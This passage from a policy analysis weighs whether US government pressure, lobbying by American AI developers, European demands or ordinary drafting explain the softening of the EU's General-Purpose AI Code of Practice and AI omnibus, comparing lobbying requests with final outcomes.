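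The first argument, that the change followed the threat, fails if another cause was already at work, as in the invented example. It is also unreliable in cases of overdetermination, when several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. Suppose the companies' request and the government's letter were each sufficient. The clause would still have gone if either one had been missing, so asking "would it have happened anyway?" suggests that neither caused it, although together they plainly did. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, follows the philosopher James Woodward in limiting this simple counterfactual question to cases without overdetermination.

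Overdetermination is different from a joint effect, in which the drafters resisted the companies and would have resisted the government alone, but gave way to both together. If the effect was joint, the clause would have survived without the letter, but if the change was overdetermined, removing American pressure would not have saved it. The public record could look identical in both cases.

More than one of the five explanations may be true. Zaks (2017) writes in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. She reexamined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan, and showed that the same evidence can support different and even contradictory conclusions depending on how the explanations are related. For instance, proof that Google lobbied against a clause would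 not rule out American coercion, and might even support it if Google had also asked Washington to intervene.

Fairfield and Charman solve this by treating each mixture as a separate explanation, such as "mostly American pressure, with some help from companies". This makes the odds usable again, but it requires distinguishing "mostly" from "about equally", and historical evidence may be too coarse for that.

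### What each explanation predicts

The details of a change can be better evidence of its cause than the fact that it happened. Wang argues that different causes of the same kind of outcome usually produce different details. If the Great Recession caused the rise of populist parties in Europe, for example, those parties should have gained most in the regions that the recession hit hardest. Overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, matters less for this kind of evidence. A letter that made no difference to whether a clause disappeared may still have affected when or how completely it disappeared.

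The details worth checking are when each change to the EU's AI rules came, which provisions it affected, whom the people behind it had to reach, and what they wrote in private. The table lists what each explanation predicts. Predictions in bold follow from only one of the five explanations, at least in its pure form. Most of the others can only slightly strengthen or weaken the case for an explanation.

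The column on private records lists the evidence that could most strongly support an explanation, but most of these records are not public. Failing to find such evidence therefore counts only slightly against an explanation. Each prediction needs checking separately for the Code and the omnibus.

| Explanation | Timing | Provisions changed | Point of access | Private records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
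| US government coercion | Changes follow threats, or the moment officials began to expect them; **they speed up and stall with trade talks** | Those Washington attacked, **including some that no company had opposed** | Commission leaders; **trade negotiators intervene in decisions on AI** | **Notes that weigh softer AI rules against tariffs or other retaliation** |
| Lobbying by US developers | Changes follow workshops, written comments or private sight of a draft, whoever is president | Costly duties for frontier models; **new wording that first appeared in a US developer's submission** | The chairs and the AI Office for the Code; the Commission for the Act | **Drafters' notes that credit a US developer's argument for a change** |
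| Lobbying by European companies and governments | Changes follow appeals from European firms or demands from national capitals | Mainly high-risk rules; **relief designed for European manufacturers** | Home governments, then the AI Board or the Council | **Government instructions that repeat a domestic company's request** |
| Competitiveness agenda | Plans to cut rules come before the US election and before specific requests about AI | **Similar cuts at the same time in EU laws unrelated to AI** | The Commission's leadership, through its general work programme | **Targets for cutting burdens, set before anyone chose which AI rules to cut** |
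| Ordinary drafting | **Gradual revision from the first draft on, with no jump after outside events** | Vague, duplicated or impractical measures; **some rules become stricter for the same technical reasons** | The chairs and working groups, without intervention from above | Notes about clarity, feasibility and the limits of the Act, **with no sign of outside pressure** |

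## Did pressure from the US government change the text?

US pressure probably didn't change the text much, as far as the public evidence shows. The Trump administration threatened the EU several times in 2025 over its digital rules, but almost all of these threats concerned laws other than the frontier AI rules. The main targets were national taxes on digital services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. Only one action in the table directly targeted the frontier AI rules, a letter about the Code of Practice that the US Mission to the EU sent in April 2025. No published account of that letter mentions a penalty.

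| Date | American act | Rules it targeted | Demand | Threatened cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | DSA and data protection law | Lighter regulation | None stated |
| 21 February | Trump's memorandum on foreign taxes and fines | Digital services taxes; also the DSA and DMA, in the fact sheet | An end to burdens that discriminate against US companies | Tariffs |
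| April | US Mission's letter | **The Code and the AI Act** | Pause the Act, or at least amend the Code | None reported |
| 27 July and 21 August | Trade deal and joint statement | "Unjustified digital trade barriers" | Mainly market access and purchases | Tariffs at twice the agreed rate |
| 25 August | Trump's social media post | Digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets rules | Removal of the rules | More tariffs, limits on chip exports |
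| 5 September | Trump's reply to an EU fine on Google | Competition fines | Withdrawal of the fines | A trade investigation that could lead to tariffs |
| November | Commerce Secretary Lutnick's demands | DSA and DMA | Scale both back | No relief from steel and aluminium tariffs |
| 16 December | US Trade Representative's statement | Taxes, fines and directives affecting US service companies | An end to them | Fees and restrictions on European service companies |
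| 23 December | Visa bans on five Europeans | Alleged censorship, including through the DSA | An end to it | Exclusion from the US |

### Warnings aimed at other laws

JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, CBS News reported. He singled out the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, according to IAPP, but announced no penalty. The speech is good evidence that EU officials knew what the new administration disliked, but it does little to show that the administration forced them to do anything.

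Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum that did include a threat. In it he announced a policy of answering discriminatory foreign taxes, fines and rules with tariffs, and told officials to look for cases, but the memorandum imposed no tariffs itself. A Future of Life Institute newsletter, relaying a report by two campaign groups, calls it an executive order, but the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, lists it as "Memorandum of February 21, 2025".

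The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025) orders a decision on whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of six countries, including France, Italy and Spain. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), also mentions the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but neither document mentions the AI Act.

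The criteria are broad enough to cover it, though. US officials were to consider any regulation that could inhibit an American company's growth, and any practice that could make it "jeopardize its intellectual property". A developer that has to describe its training methods to the AI Office could claim both kinds of harm. Trump also ordered that American companies be given a way to report foreign rules that hurt them.

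Meta intended to complain. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told a Brussels event that month that the company would make sure the administration understood its experience in Europe. So US officials could have applied the February threat to the AI Act if a company complained and they agreed. The next sign of American interest in the Code was a letter.

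### The US Mission's letter

On 25 April, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) revealed that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments about the third draft of the code. The letter is not public. Bloomberg's reporters relied on people familiar with it, but *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes from a copy that POLITICO obtained. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a detailed American commentary that the author's outlet had seen. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the letter had arrived. The letter's general content is therefore well established, though its full wording is not.

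The Americans asked the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act or, failing that, to fix the Code. Bertuzzi calls this a démarche, a formal diplomatic request, and lists five changes they wanted: more flexibility, less prescription, a closer fit with the Act, stronger protection of trade secrets, and a clearer relationship with EU copyright law. Haeck quotes the complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". The Mission also appealed to the Commission's new emphasis on innovation. Volpicelli and colleagues add that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and offered EU officials help from American technology experts.

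Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the Mission went further and insisted that the EU withdraw the Code. But Agence Europe was relaying Bloomberg, and neither Haeck nor Bertuzzi describes so strong a demand. The difference affects whether we judge the letter a success, because the EU refused to withdraw the Code but could easily satisfy a demand not to adopt it "in its current form". The chairs were going to revise the third draft anyway.

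The letter made no explicit threat, but EU officials could have connected it with the February memorandum on their own, so it could still have put pressure on them. The choice of recipients also made sense, because national governments had a say through the AI Board. Some of them may have argued the American case there, but the Board still endorsed the Code.

### How far it repeated the developers' complaints

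Haeck writes that the letter echoed many concerns of US technology companies and their lobbyists. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes parts of the draft as "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". Volpicelli and colleagues report that a Google executive had objected in February to the guidelines on copyright and third-party testing. Industry comments on the third draft also warned about trade secrets.

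The next table compares the five American requests with the final Code.

| American request | Had industry already complained? | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More flexibility | Yes | Looser in places, for instance on external evaluation |
| Less prescription | Yes | Lighter safety measures, though a tech trade group still found the Code too prescriptive |
| Closer fit with the Act | Yes | Still has risk tiers and fixed reporting deadlines that the Act lacks |
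| Stronger protection of trade secrets | Yes | Public summaries may omit sensitive commercial information, but the AI Office gets an unredacted framework |
| Clearer relationship with copyright law | Yes, about the copyright rules generally | Several copyright commitments became stricter |

The US government scores moderately well on preference attainment, but American developers would get nearly the same score for the same changes. If the letter did influence the chairs, the chance that the safety chapter would come out lighter than the third draft might be 90%. Without any letter, the chance might still have been 70%, because developers had been complaining for months. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a lighter chapter is only very weak evidence that the letter influenced the chairs.

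The copyright chapter became stricter even though developers disliked it and the US government had raised the subject, which fits poorly with the coercion explanation. The safety chairs may have been more receptive than the copyright chairs, but an order from the Commission's leadership to satisfy the US government would presumably have reached both groups.

Among the American requests, the call to pause the whole Act comes closest to one that the US government made before companies did, although European companies later asked for a delay as well. On 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock" and "no pause", as IAPP reported. The request failed for frontier AI, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time.

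### From the letter to the final Code

The Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the Code a week after the letter became public, but an AI Office official attributed the delay to requests to extend the consultations (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official didn't say who had made the requests, so the US government could have been one of the parties asking.

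Publishing the Code on 10 July instead of 2 May does not look like a favour to Washington, because the duties kept their starting date and developers had only 23 days to study the text before the law applied to them. Other disputes could also explain the delay. Stieffatre, in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*, reports that members of the European Parliament criticised the draft for making some safeguards voluntary, while European digital associations complained that it added paperwork.

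The American criticism did reach the drafters. In mid-May Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, said they should treat the letter as helpful suggestions for improving the Code (Hersey, 2025, *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*). The coercion explanation therefore meets a necessary condition, because at least one chair knew of the American demands while he could still act on them. But he would probably have been just as polite about comments from any other participant, and most of these requests can't have been new to him.

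Agence Europe had expected the fourth version of the Code on 2 May, so the chairs may have had a nearly complete text by late April. If so, comparing it with the July version would show which clauses disappeared only after the letter, which would be a much better test of the effect of US pressure than anything now public.

Most of the leading American developers signed the Code despite their government's opposition to the draft. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began". It thanked the drafters for the chance to comment, but still worried that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe. The signatures show that these companies could accept the Code without a pause in the Act, but they don't establish whether the letter led to the improvement.

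### The trade deal

The chairs finished the Code while the EU and the US were negotiating over tariffs, which is the most suspicious fact about its timing. The Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side". Her phrase "from our side" doesn't rule out that the Americans had raised them.

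The US and the EU announced a trade deal on 27 July, 17 days after the Code was published. The US would charge a 15% tariff on most EU goods, half the rate it had originally threatened, according to TRT World. PYMNTS's *EU Technology Regulations Survive in US Trade Deal* (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that American companies appeared to have won no relief from the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act.

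The European Commission (2025) claimed that the deal "fully respects the EU's regulatory sovereignty". It would have claimed this even if it had made a private promise, so the American reaction is more informative. Two days after the deal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "the attack on our tech companies" would be discussed in further talks, according to heise online's *EU-US customs deal*. This suggests that he had not already won a concession on the issue, though he may have won one and wanted more.

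The written terms followed on 21 August. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), both sides promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining them. The EU confirms that it will not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Code, the DSA or the DMA. A US negotiator could argue that the AI Act is an unjustified barrier, but the EU did not agree in the statement that it is one.

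Elsewhere in the same statement, the EU promised to address American producers' concerns about its deforestation law, seek more flexibility in its carbon border charge, and propose changes to the civil liability rules in its law on corporate supply chains. The Commission published these concessions even though they were embarrassing and concerned politically sensitive laws, so if it had also traded away AI rules, we might expect a similar sentence about them. The EU could still have made a secret promise, and a concession already built into the Code would not have needed a mention in August. But according to TRT World's summary of a Financial Times report, the dispute that held up the statement was about the DSA.

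The dates also give little support to the coercion explanation. If the Commission had seen the Code as a bargaining chip, it could have held it back until it had a tariff agreement. Instead, it published the Code before the deal and endorsed it five days after, one day before the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect. That legal deadline explains both dates well enough.

### Threats that came too late for the Code

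No American threat made after 10 July could have changed the wording of the Code. Trump's threats in August and September could still have influenced the AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November. His August post covered digital taxes and rules like the DSA and DMA, and his September threat followed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google.

Yet the omnibus left the DSA and DMA alone. The day before proposing it, Virkkunen opened three DMA investigations into cloud services, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Lutnick then told European officials that their changes did not go far enough, and made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on scaling back the DSA and DMA. If the Commission relaxed the AI Act in the hope of lower tariffs, the change did not meet that condition.

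If the US did coerce the EU, the AI Act may have been the easiest concession because many European companies also wanted relief from it. This is plausible, but American pressure would then be at most one cause, alongside European demand. It also doesn't explain why the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems while the duties of American frontier developers stayed in force.

The December measures came after the proposal as well. The US Trade Representative named European companies that might face retaliation, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the US. He had worked on both the DSA and the AI Act, but American officials attacked him over the DSA. These measures could have influenced only the 2026 negotiations, which ended with the frontier duties intact and more powers for the AI Office.

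American policy could also have influenced the omnibus without any threat. Another CEPA article, on a possible "Washington effect", describes European leaders who feared falling behind as the US loosened its own AI rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) similarly listed American disapproval among several reasons for changing attitudes to the Act, alongside changes of government within the EU. If Europeans relaxed the Act to keep up with a less regulated competitor, that counts as part of the competitiveness agenda rather than as a response to coercion.

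### Did officials give way before anyone asked?

The evidence so far concerns pressure that American officials applied openly. EU officials may instead have softened the Code to avoid a fight they expected. They had good reason to, because a quarrel over AI rules could have put much more than trade at risk. In the joint statement, the EU plans to buy large amounts of American energy and weapons and at least $40 billion of AI chips.

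The third draft contains the change that best fits this idea. It appeared a month after Vance's speech and before the Mission's letter. Fortune (2025) traced this change through the drafts. In the first, the chairs listed large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. In the second, from December 2024, they stopped naming disinformation but kept large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values. Both drafts also included large-scale discrimination. In the third, the chairs made it optional for developers to consider risks to democratic processes and to non-discrimination.

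Benifei, the parliamentary negotiator who later criticised the final Code, suspected American pressure. He told Fortune it would be "very naive" to think the change could make the Trump administration happy. The subject and timing are consistent with his suspicion. Vance had complained in Paris about the EU "policing so-called misinformation", and even the first narrowing came after Trump's election, when officials could guess what he would object to.

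But the change would have had much the same timing and subject if developers had argued against testing for loosely defined social harms, or if the chairs had found such harms too hard to measure. This evidence seems to favour anticipation over ordinary drafting by a likelihood ratio of 2 at most, and over lobbying by developers by a ratio closer to 1. Benifei also left a meeting with the AI Office's experts hopeful that they would reverse the change. If they had made it on political orders, they would have had less reason to encourage him, though they may just have been tactful.

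In the week the letter became public, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million, which a White House spokesman called "economic extortion". If the Commission had softened the AI rules to avoid provoking Washington, it should have been cautious about these fines too. Perhaps officials gave way on AI so that they could be firm about platforms. In that case they would have wanted the Americans to know about the concession, since it could hardly earn goodwill otherwise. Notes for a meeting with US officials that presented the softer Code as a friendly gesture would be strong evidence of this, as would messages from the Commission's trade department asking the AI Office to drop particular clauses before a round of talks. No such notes or messages are public.

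Fear of Washington could also have changed the text indirectly. Tech Policy Press published an argument that some people in the EU were measuring the Code's success by whether large American companies signed it, partly to calm transatlantic tensions. Companies could then demand changes by threatening not to sign. In that case, the US government would have made their signatures more important to the EU without requesting any particular edit, and the developers would have requested the edits themselves. Evidence for this would be a Commission official warning the chairs that a company would not sign because of a clause, and giving diplomatic reasons for wanting its signature. The warning without those reasons would be weak evidence, because a voluntary code needs signatories under any US administration.

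## What did US developers ask for, and what did they get?

American developers got some of what they asked for, but not what they seem to have wanted most. They avoided some paperwork, and the chairs removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every frontier developer must assess. But external evaluation stayed compulsory in most cases, and external evaluators may get a kind of access that several developers had called a "red line".

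The evidence here is better than for the US Mission's letter because Germany makes lobbyists publish papers they send to its government. These four papers date from before that letter became public.

| Sent in 2025 | Sender | Recipient | Paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February | Microsoft | Economy ministry | Two pages on the second draft |
| 17 February | Google | Finance ministry | Two-page summary of objections to the second draft |
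| 25 February | Google | Digital ministry | Seven-page joint paper by several developers on the second draft |
| 8 April | Microsoft | Economy ministry | Five pages on the third draft |

The dates and recipients come from two 2025 entries in the Bundestag lobby register, Microsoft's on the AI Act (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*) and Google's on the Code (*Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*). German ministries couldn't edit the Code, but Germany had a seat on the AI Board. The companies behind the joint paper also appealed directly to the chairs, so the drafters presumably heard the same arguments.

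### Requests about the second draft

The companies mainly complained that the chairs were using the Code to add duties lawmakers had left out of the Act. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objected that the draft revived ideas lawmakers had debated and rejected. Microsoft argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that detailed rules would lock in safety methods that are still changing. Its example was a rule that would have made developers commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours.

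The joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* has the most detailed list of requests. Google filed it without naming the other companies. The next table covers the requests from these three papers that matter most for frontier models. KPIs (key performance indicators) were the draft's proposed measures of whether a developer was keeping its commitments.

| Request | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
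| Remove large-scale discrimination from the mandatory risks | Optional from the third draft on | Granted |
| Drop or loosen the KPIs | Gone from the third draft | Granted |
| End six-monthly checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for concern | Granted |
| Cut public reporting | Public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Partly granted |
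| Make external evaluation optional | Compulsory before release, with two exceptions | Partly granted |
| Give evaluators access only through an API | Evaluators need "adequate access", which can go much deeper | Refused |
| Stop evaluators from publishing their results | After release, a developer can normally delay publication by 30 business days at most | Refused |
| Remove the specific rules on protecting stored model weights | Security duties remain | Refused |

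The companies got the most of what they asked for on paperwork and the least on what outsiders may see and publish. Their "red line" was giving evaluators more than API access. An API is the ordinary interface through which customers send prompts to a model, and it doesn't let evaluators look inside the model. The companies argued that deeper access would create security holes and expose intellectual property. The final rule, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), lists access to activations (the model's internal signals) and to the version with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access. Because these are only examples, a developer could still argue that less is adequate for a particular test.

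These results don't measure the success of the whole lobbying effort, because the joint paper contains dozens of requests and a different selection would give a different mix of successes and failures.

### Microsoft's six requests in April

Microsoft's later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is a better test because its list of recommendations is short and the chairs had only one public version left to write. Its complaint that the draft was "overly complex" resembled the US Mission's. Six of the paper's requests concern how developers test frontier models and report on them.

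| Microsoft's request | Final Code | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make external evaluation optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions | Partly granted |
| Drop the early adequacy assessment of each model | Gone as a separate duty | Granted |
| Drop credentials for evaluators | Evaluators still need expertise, but it can be academic or professional | Partly granted |
| Move harmful manipulation out of the mandatory risks | Still mandatory | Refused |
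| Drop the reporting of near misses | Deadlines cover only serious incidents, but near misses still count in risk assessment | Partly granted |
| Test only in languages the developer claims to support | General duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations, without Microsoft's limit | Unclear |

Microsoft therefore got one request in full, three in part, and one not at all. The outcome on languages depends largely on whether the AI Office thinks a state-of-the-art evaluation has to cover languages the developer doesn't support.

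US developers' only outright win was on timing. The third draft would have required a developer to send the AI Office a forecast of a model's capabilities, along with plans for assessing and reducing its risks, four weeks after first notifying the Commission of the model. Microsoft pointed out that training would usually still be under way, so the assessment would be premature and possibly misleading. It suggested moving the useful parts into the developer's general safety framework and the report due at release.

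The chairs did something very similar. The final text by Samwald and colleagues kept a four-week deadline but applied it to confirming the framework, which includes estimates of when future models will reach higher levels of risk. This is the closest match between a Microsoft request and the final Code. But Microsoft's practical argument was unusually good, and the chairs might have accepted it from anyone.

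Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external evaluation rather than require it, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified evaluators. The final Code's exceptions resemble two of these conditions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. But the first exception didn't have to come from Microsoft, because the joint paper quotes a similar condition, apparently from the chairs' second draft.

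The developers had a serious legal argument on this point. Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who does it, and as Microsoft noted, Recital 114 of the Act mentions both internal and external testing. DOT Europe, an internet lobby group, made the same complaint to Euronews (2025) when the third draft appeared. The Code is voluntary, so a company that prefers to do its own testing can comply in another way. But this only partly answers the objection, because companies that don't sign still have to measure themselves against the Code.

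Microsoft made a similar argument about near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and Microsoft thought "near miss" was too vague to add. Samwald and colleagues justified tracking early signs on the grounds that a developer may have lost or overwritten the relevant information by the time it learns of an incident. Near misses can also trigger an early review of the framework.

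Microsoft objected that requiring credentials such as a PhD would exclude engineers who run many of the tests. The final Code accepts professional experience, but it still requires evaluators to be qualified, so a strict scorer could count this as a refusal.

Microsoft also asked the chairs to merge overlapping commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final safety chapter has ten. Having fewer commitments doesn't necessarily mean lighter duties, because a merged commitment can keep every duty from the ones it replaced.

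Developers did not all want the same things. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, regretted that the third draft reduced transparency and considered this reduction a problem for smaller companies. Microsoft's score is therefore a poor measure of how well developers did as a group.

### How discrimination became optional

The strongest evidence that the developers had influence is the change in how the code treated large-scale illegal discrimination. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft required every frontier developer to assess five risks: large-scale illegal discrimination, cyber offences, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale harmful manipulation and loss of human oversight. That draft also had a separate list of additional risks that developers could choose to consider.

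*Coded for Privileged Access* is an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on politics. They obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft then each asked the chairs, in identical wording, to move discrimination to the optional list. The change appeared in the third draft, under which a developer had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

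The joint paper in the German register contains Google's version of the request. The companies argued that discrimination doesn't arise from what makes frontier models unusually capable, and that it depends heavily on "system-level deployment decisions". By their argument, whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends largely on how people build and use it, and a much weaker model could discriminate too. Microsoft's two-page February paper doesn't mention the subject, so the campaigners must have found its request elsewhere, possibly in the ten-page paper that Microsoft sent to the economy ministry on the same day.

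The identical wording is strong evidence that the two companies coordinated, but much weaker evidence that they changed the drafters' minds, because the match is between two lobbying papers. In the joint paper, the companies supported their request by citing an open question about discrimination that the chairs had put on the feedback form. The chairs were evidently already wondering whether discrimination belonged on the list, which complicates the campaigners' account.

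Suppose the change had a 90% chance of happening if the developers persuaded the chairs, and a 60% chance if the chairs were settling a doubt of their own. The change would then be only 1.5 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. But earlier lobbying may have caused that doubt. The companies thanked the chairs for considering their complaints about the first draft, and welcomed the second draft's removal of misinformation from the list.

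In its April paper, Microsoft argued against keeping harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, in almost the same words as the joint paper's case against discrimination. The chairs kept manipulation on the list. If they had simply accepted whatever the large developers argued, they would probably have removed it too. This suggests that the argument worked on discrimination partly because the chairs already doubted that discrimination belonged on the list, though they may also have been reluctant to remove another risk after the reaction to the first removal.

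In February the companies had called the narrower wording on manipulation an improvement in their joint paper. By April, after assessing the risk of discrimination had become optional, Microsoft wanted the same for manipulation. Microsoft may have wanted this all along, or it may have asked for more because its first request had succeeded.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including negotiators of the Act, expressed "great concern" to Commissioner Virkkunen about the removal of discrimination, and the dispute reached the press on 25 March. Civil society groups also objected. The Center for Democracy and Technology responded to the companies' central argument in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that because so many applications are built on the same few models, those models can amplify existing harms through scale alone,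 even if their new capabilities aren't the source. In a joint letter, the organisation and other groups added that the international scientific report on AI safety already lists biased outputs among the well-established harms.

Both sides claimed to be defending the Act as lawmakers had passed it. The companies cited its definition of systemic risk, which refers to high-impact capabilities, and the critics cited its recitals, which mention bias and discrimination. Because neither reading is absurd, it is easier to believe that the chairs could have chosen the narrower one without much pressure.

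The final Code did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every developer must assess. It does require developers to consider broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any that are systemic, but a developer can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

### Workshops and late drafts

Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the companies building general-purpose models had their own workshops, which about 350 other organisations could not attend. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was among the European companies invited.

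The others attended large online meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute themselves, and participants said they never received the promised workshop minutes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

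In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, since there were only a little over 30 developers and about 350 other organisations. But most of the others could do little more than send in comments, while developers could explain their objections to the chairs in small meetings and so didn't need a majority in the large ones.

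There was also a good reason for the workshops: experts who write rules about training need to know what is feasible, and only a few companies have trained a frontier model. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The EU included civil society, which the Act hadn't required, and developers got direct access in return.

Both sides complained about the pace of the process. In December 2024 CCIA Europe (2024), the technology trade group, protested that participants had too little time to comment, and a European writers' organisation later complained to Virkkunen that the procedure was rushed. Short deadlines probably hurt small organisations more. One non-profit worker told the campaigners that the largest technology companies have more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. In January 2025 Google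 sent the German economy ministry a 102-page document about the Code, which a group with only one or two people working on the subject would struggle to match.

Corporate Europe Observatory describes the companies' lobbying budgets as already massive and growing. That money may help explain how developers could comment on every measure in such detail, but it can't explain why they won some requests and lost others, because the same budgets paid for all of them.

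The campaigners also questioned the choice of consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone and Intellera had commercial ties to American model developers, and the third partner, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafting. This gave them some opportunity to make an argument more or less prominent. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and the investigation gives no example of a summary that favoured a client.

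The most valuable privilege US developers received may have been access to the Code's text shortly before publication. On 30 June, ten days before the Code appeared, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society wrote in Tech Policy Press that leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. This fits the complaint by members of Parliament about late access, though the two accounts may share a source. If these accounts are right, the companies could object to specific sentences while everyone else was working from a draft more than three months old. Comparing the text the companies saw with the final version would show whether they used this access successfully.

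### The threat not to sign

A developer could put pressure on the chairs by refusing to sign, because everyone involved knew that a voluntary code with no major signatories would be useless and embarrassing. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

Meta made the first threat in February 2025, months before the Code was finished, when its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. But staying outside the Code makes it harder for companies to prove compliance. Nemitz and Oueslati also pointed out that the Commission could give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures, possibly in a stricter version.

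The main American developers differed on whether to sign the Code. On 18 July, Microsoft's president said the company would probably sign, while Meta refused, as Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the whole Code, but warned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. xAI also had strong reservations and accepted only the safety chapter.

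Google and Microsoft signed a Code that kept external evaluation and allowed deeper access than the joint paper had accepted. Either the "red line" was partly a bargaining position, or the final wording was flexible enough for Google to accept. Meta made the firmest threat and did not get a text it was willing to sign. Refusing to sign didn't give a company a veto, though it could still have won smaller concessions. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the software lobby BSA, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final text's greater flexibility, better protection of trade secrets and closer fit with the Act.

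The frontier AI rules may not have been the main obstacle to signing. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the other two. A non-profit representative told the campaigners that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft relaxed the copyright rules by requiring developers only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about third-party datasets, instead of checking them. The July text reversed some of this gain for developers by making several commitments stricter. If the threat not to sign had been decisive, we would expect the final round to have favoured developers on copyright, the subject they cared about most.

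### The omnibus and the lobbying papers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later compared the AI omnibus with the technology industry's lobbying papers and took the similarities as evidence of influence. That inference is weaker than it was for the Code, although American companies were still lobbying on the Act. Microsoft's register entry, for example, includes a five-page paper sent to Germany's digital ministry on 20 October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

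The change to the discrimination clause came only a few weeks after the request, which concerned one item on a short list. The omnibus mainly delayed the high-risk rules. European companies wanted that delay too, so the match between request and outcome doesn't show whose request mattered. A lobbying paper can also resemble a proposal because the company had already heard about the Commission's plans and decided to support them.

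Comparisons of this kind also tend to leave out the requests that failed. A researcher who starts from the changes in a law and looks for papers that requested them will find many matches, because large companies comment on almost everything. Counting what happened to every request in the papers gives a lower success rate, as it does for Microsoft's April list. For the omnibus, that count would have to include the frontier developers' own duties, which did not change, and the AI Office's wider powers over systems such as ChatGPT.

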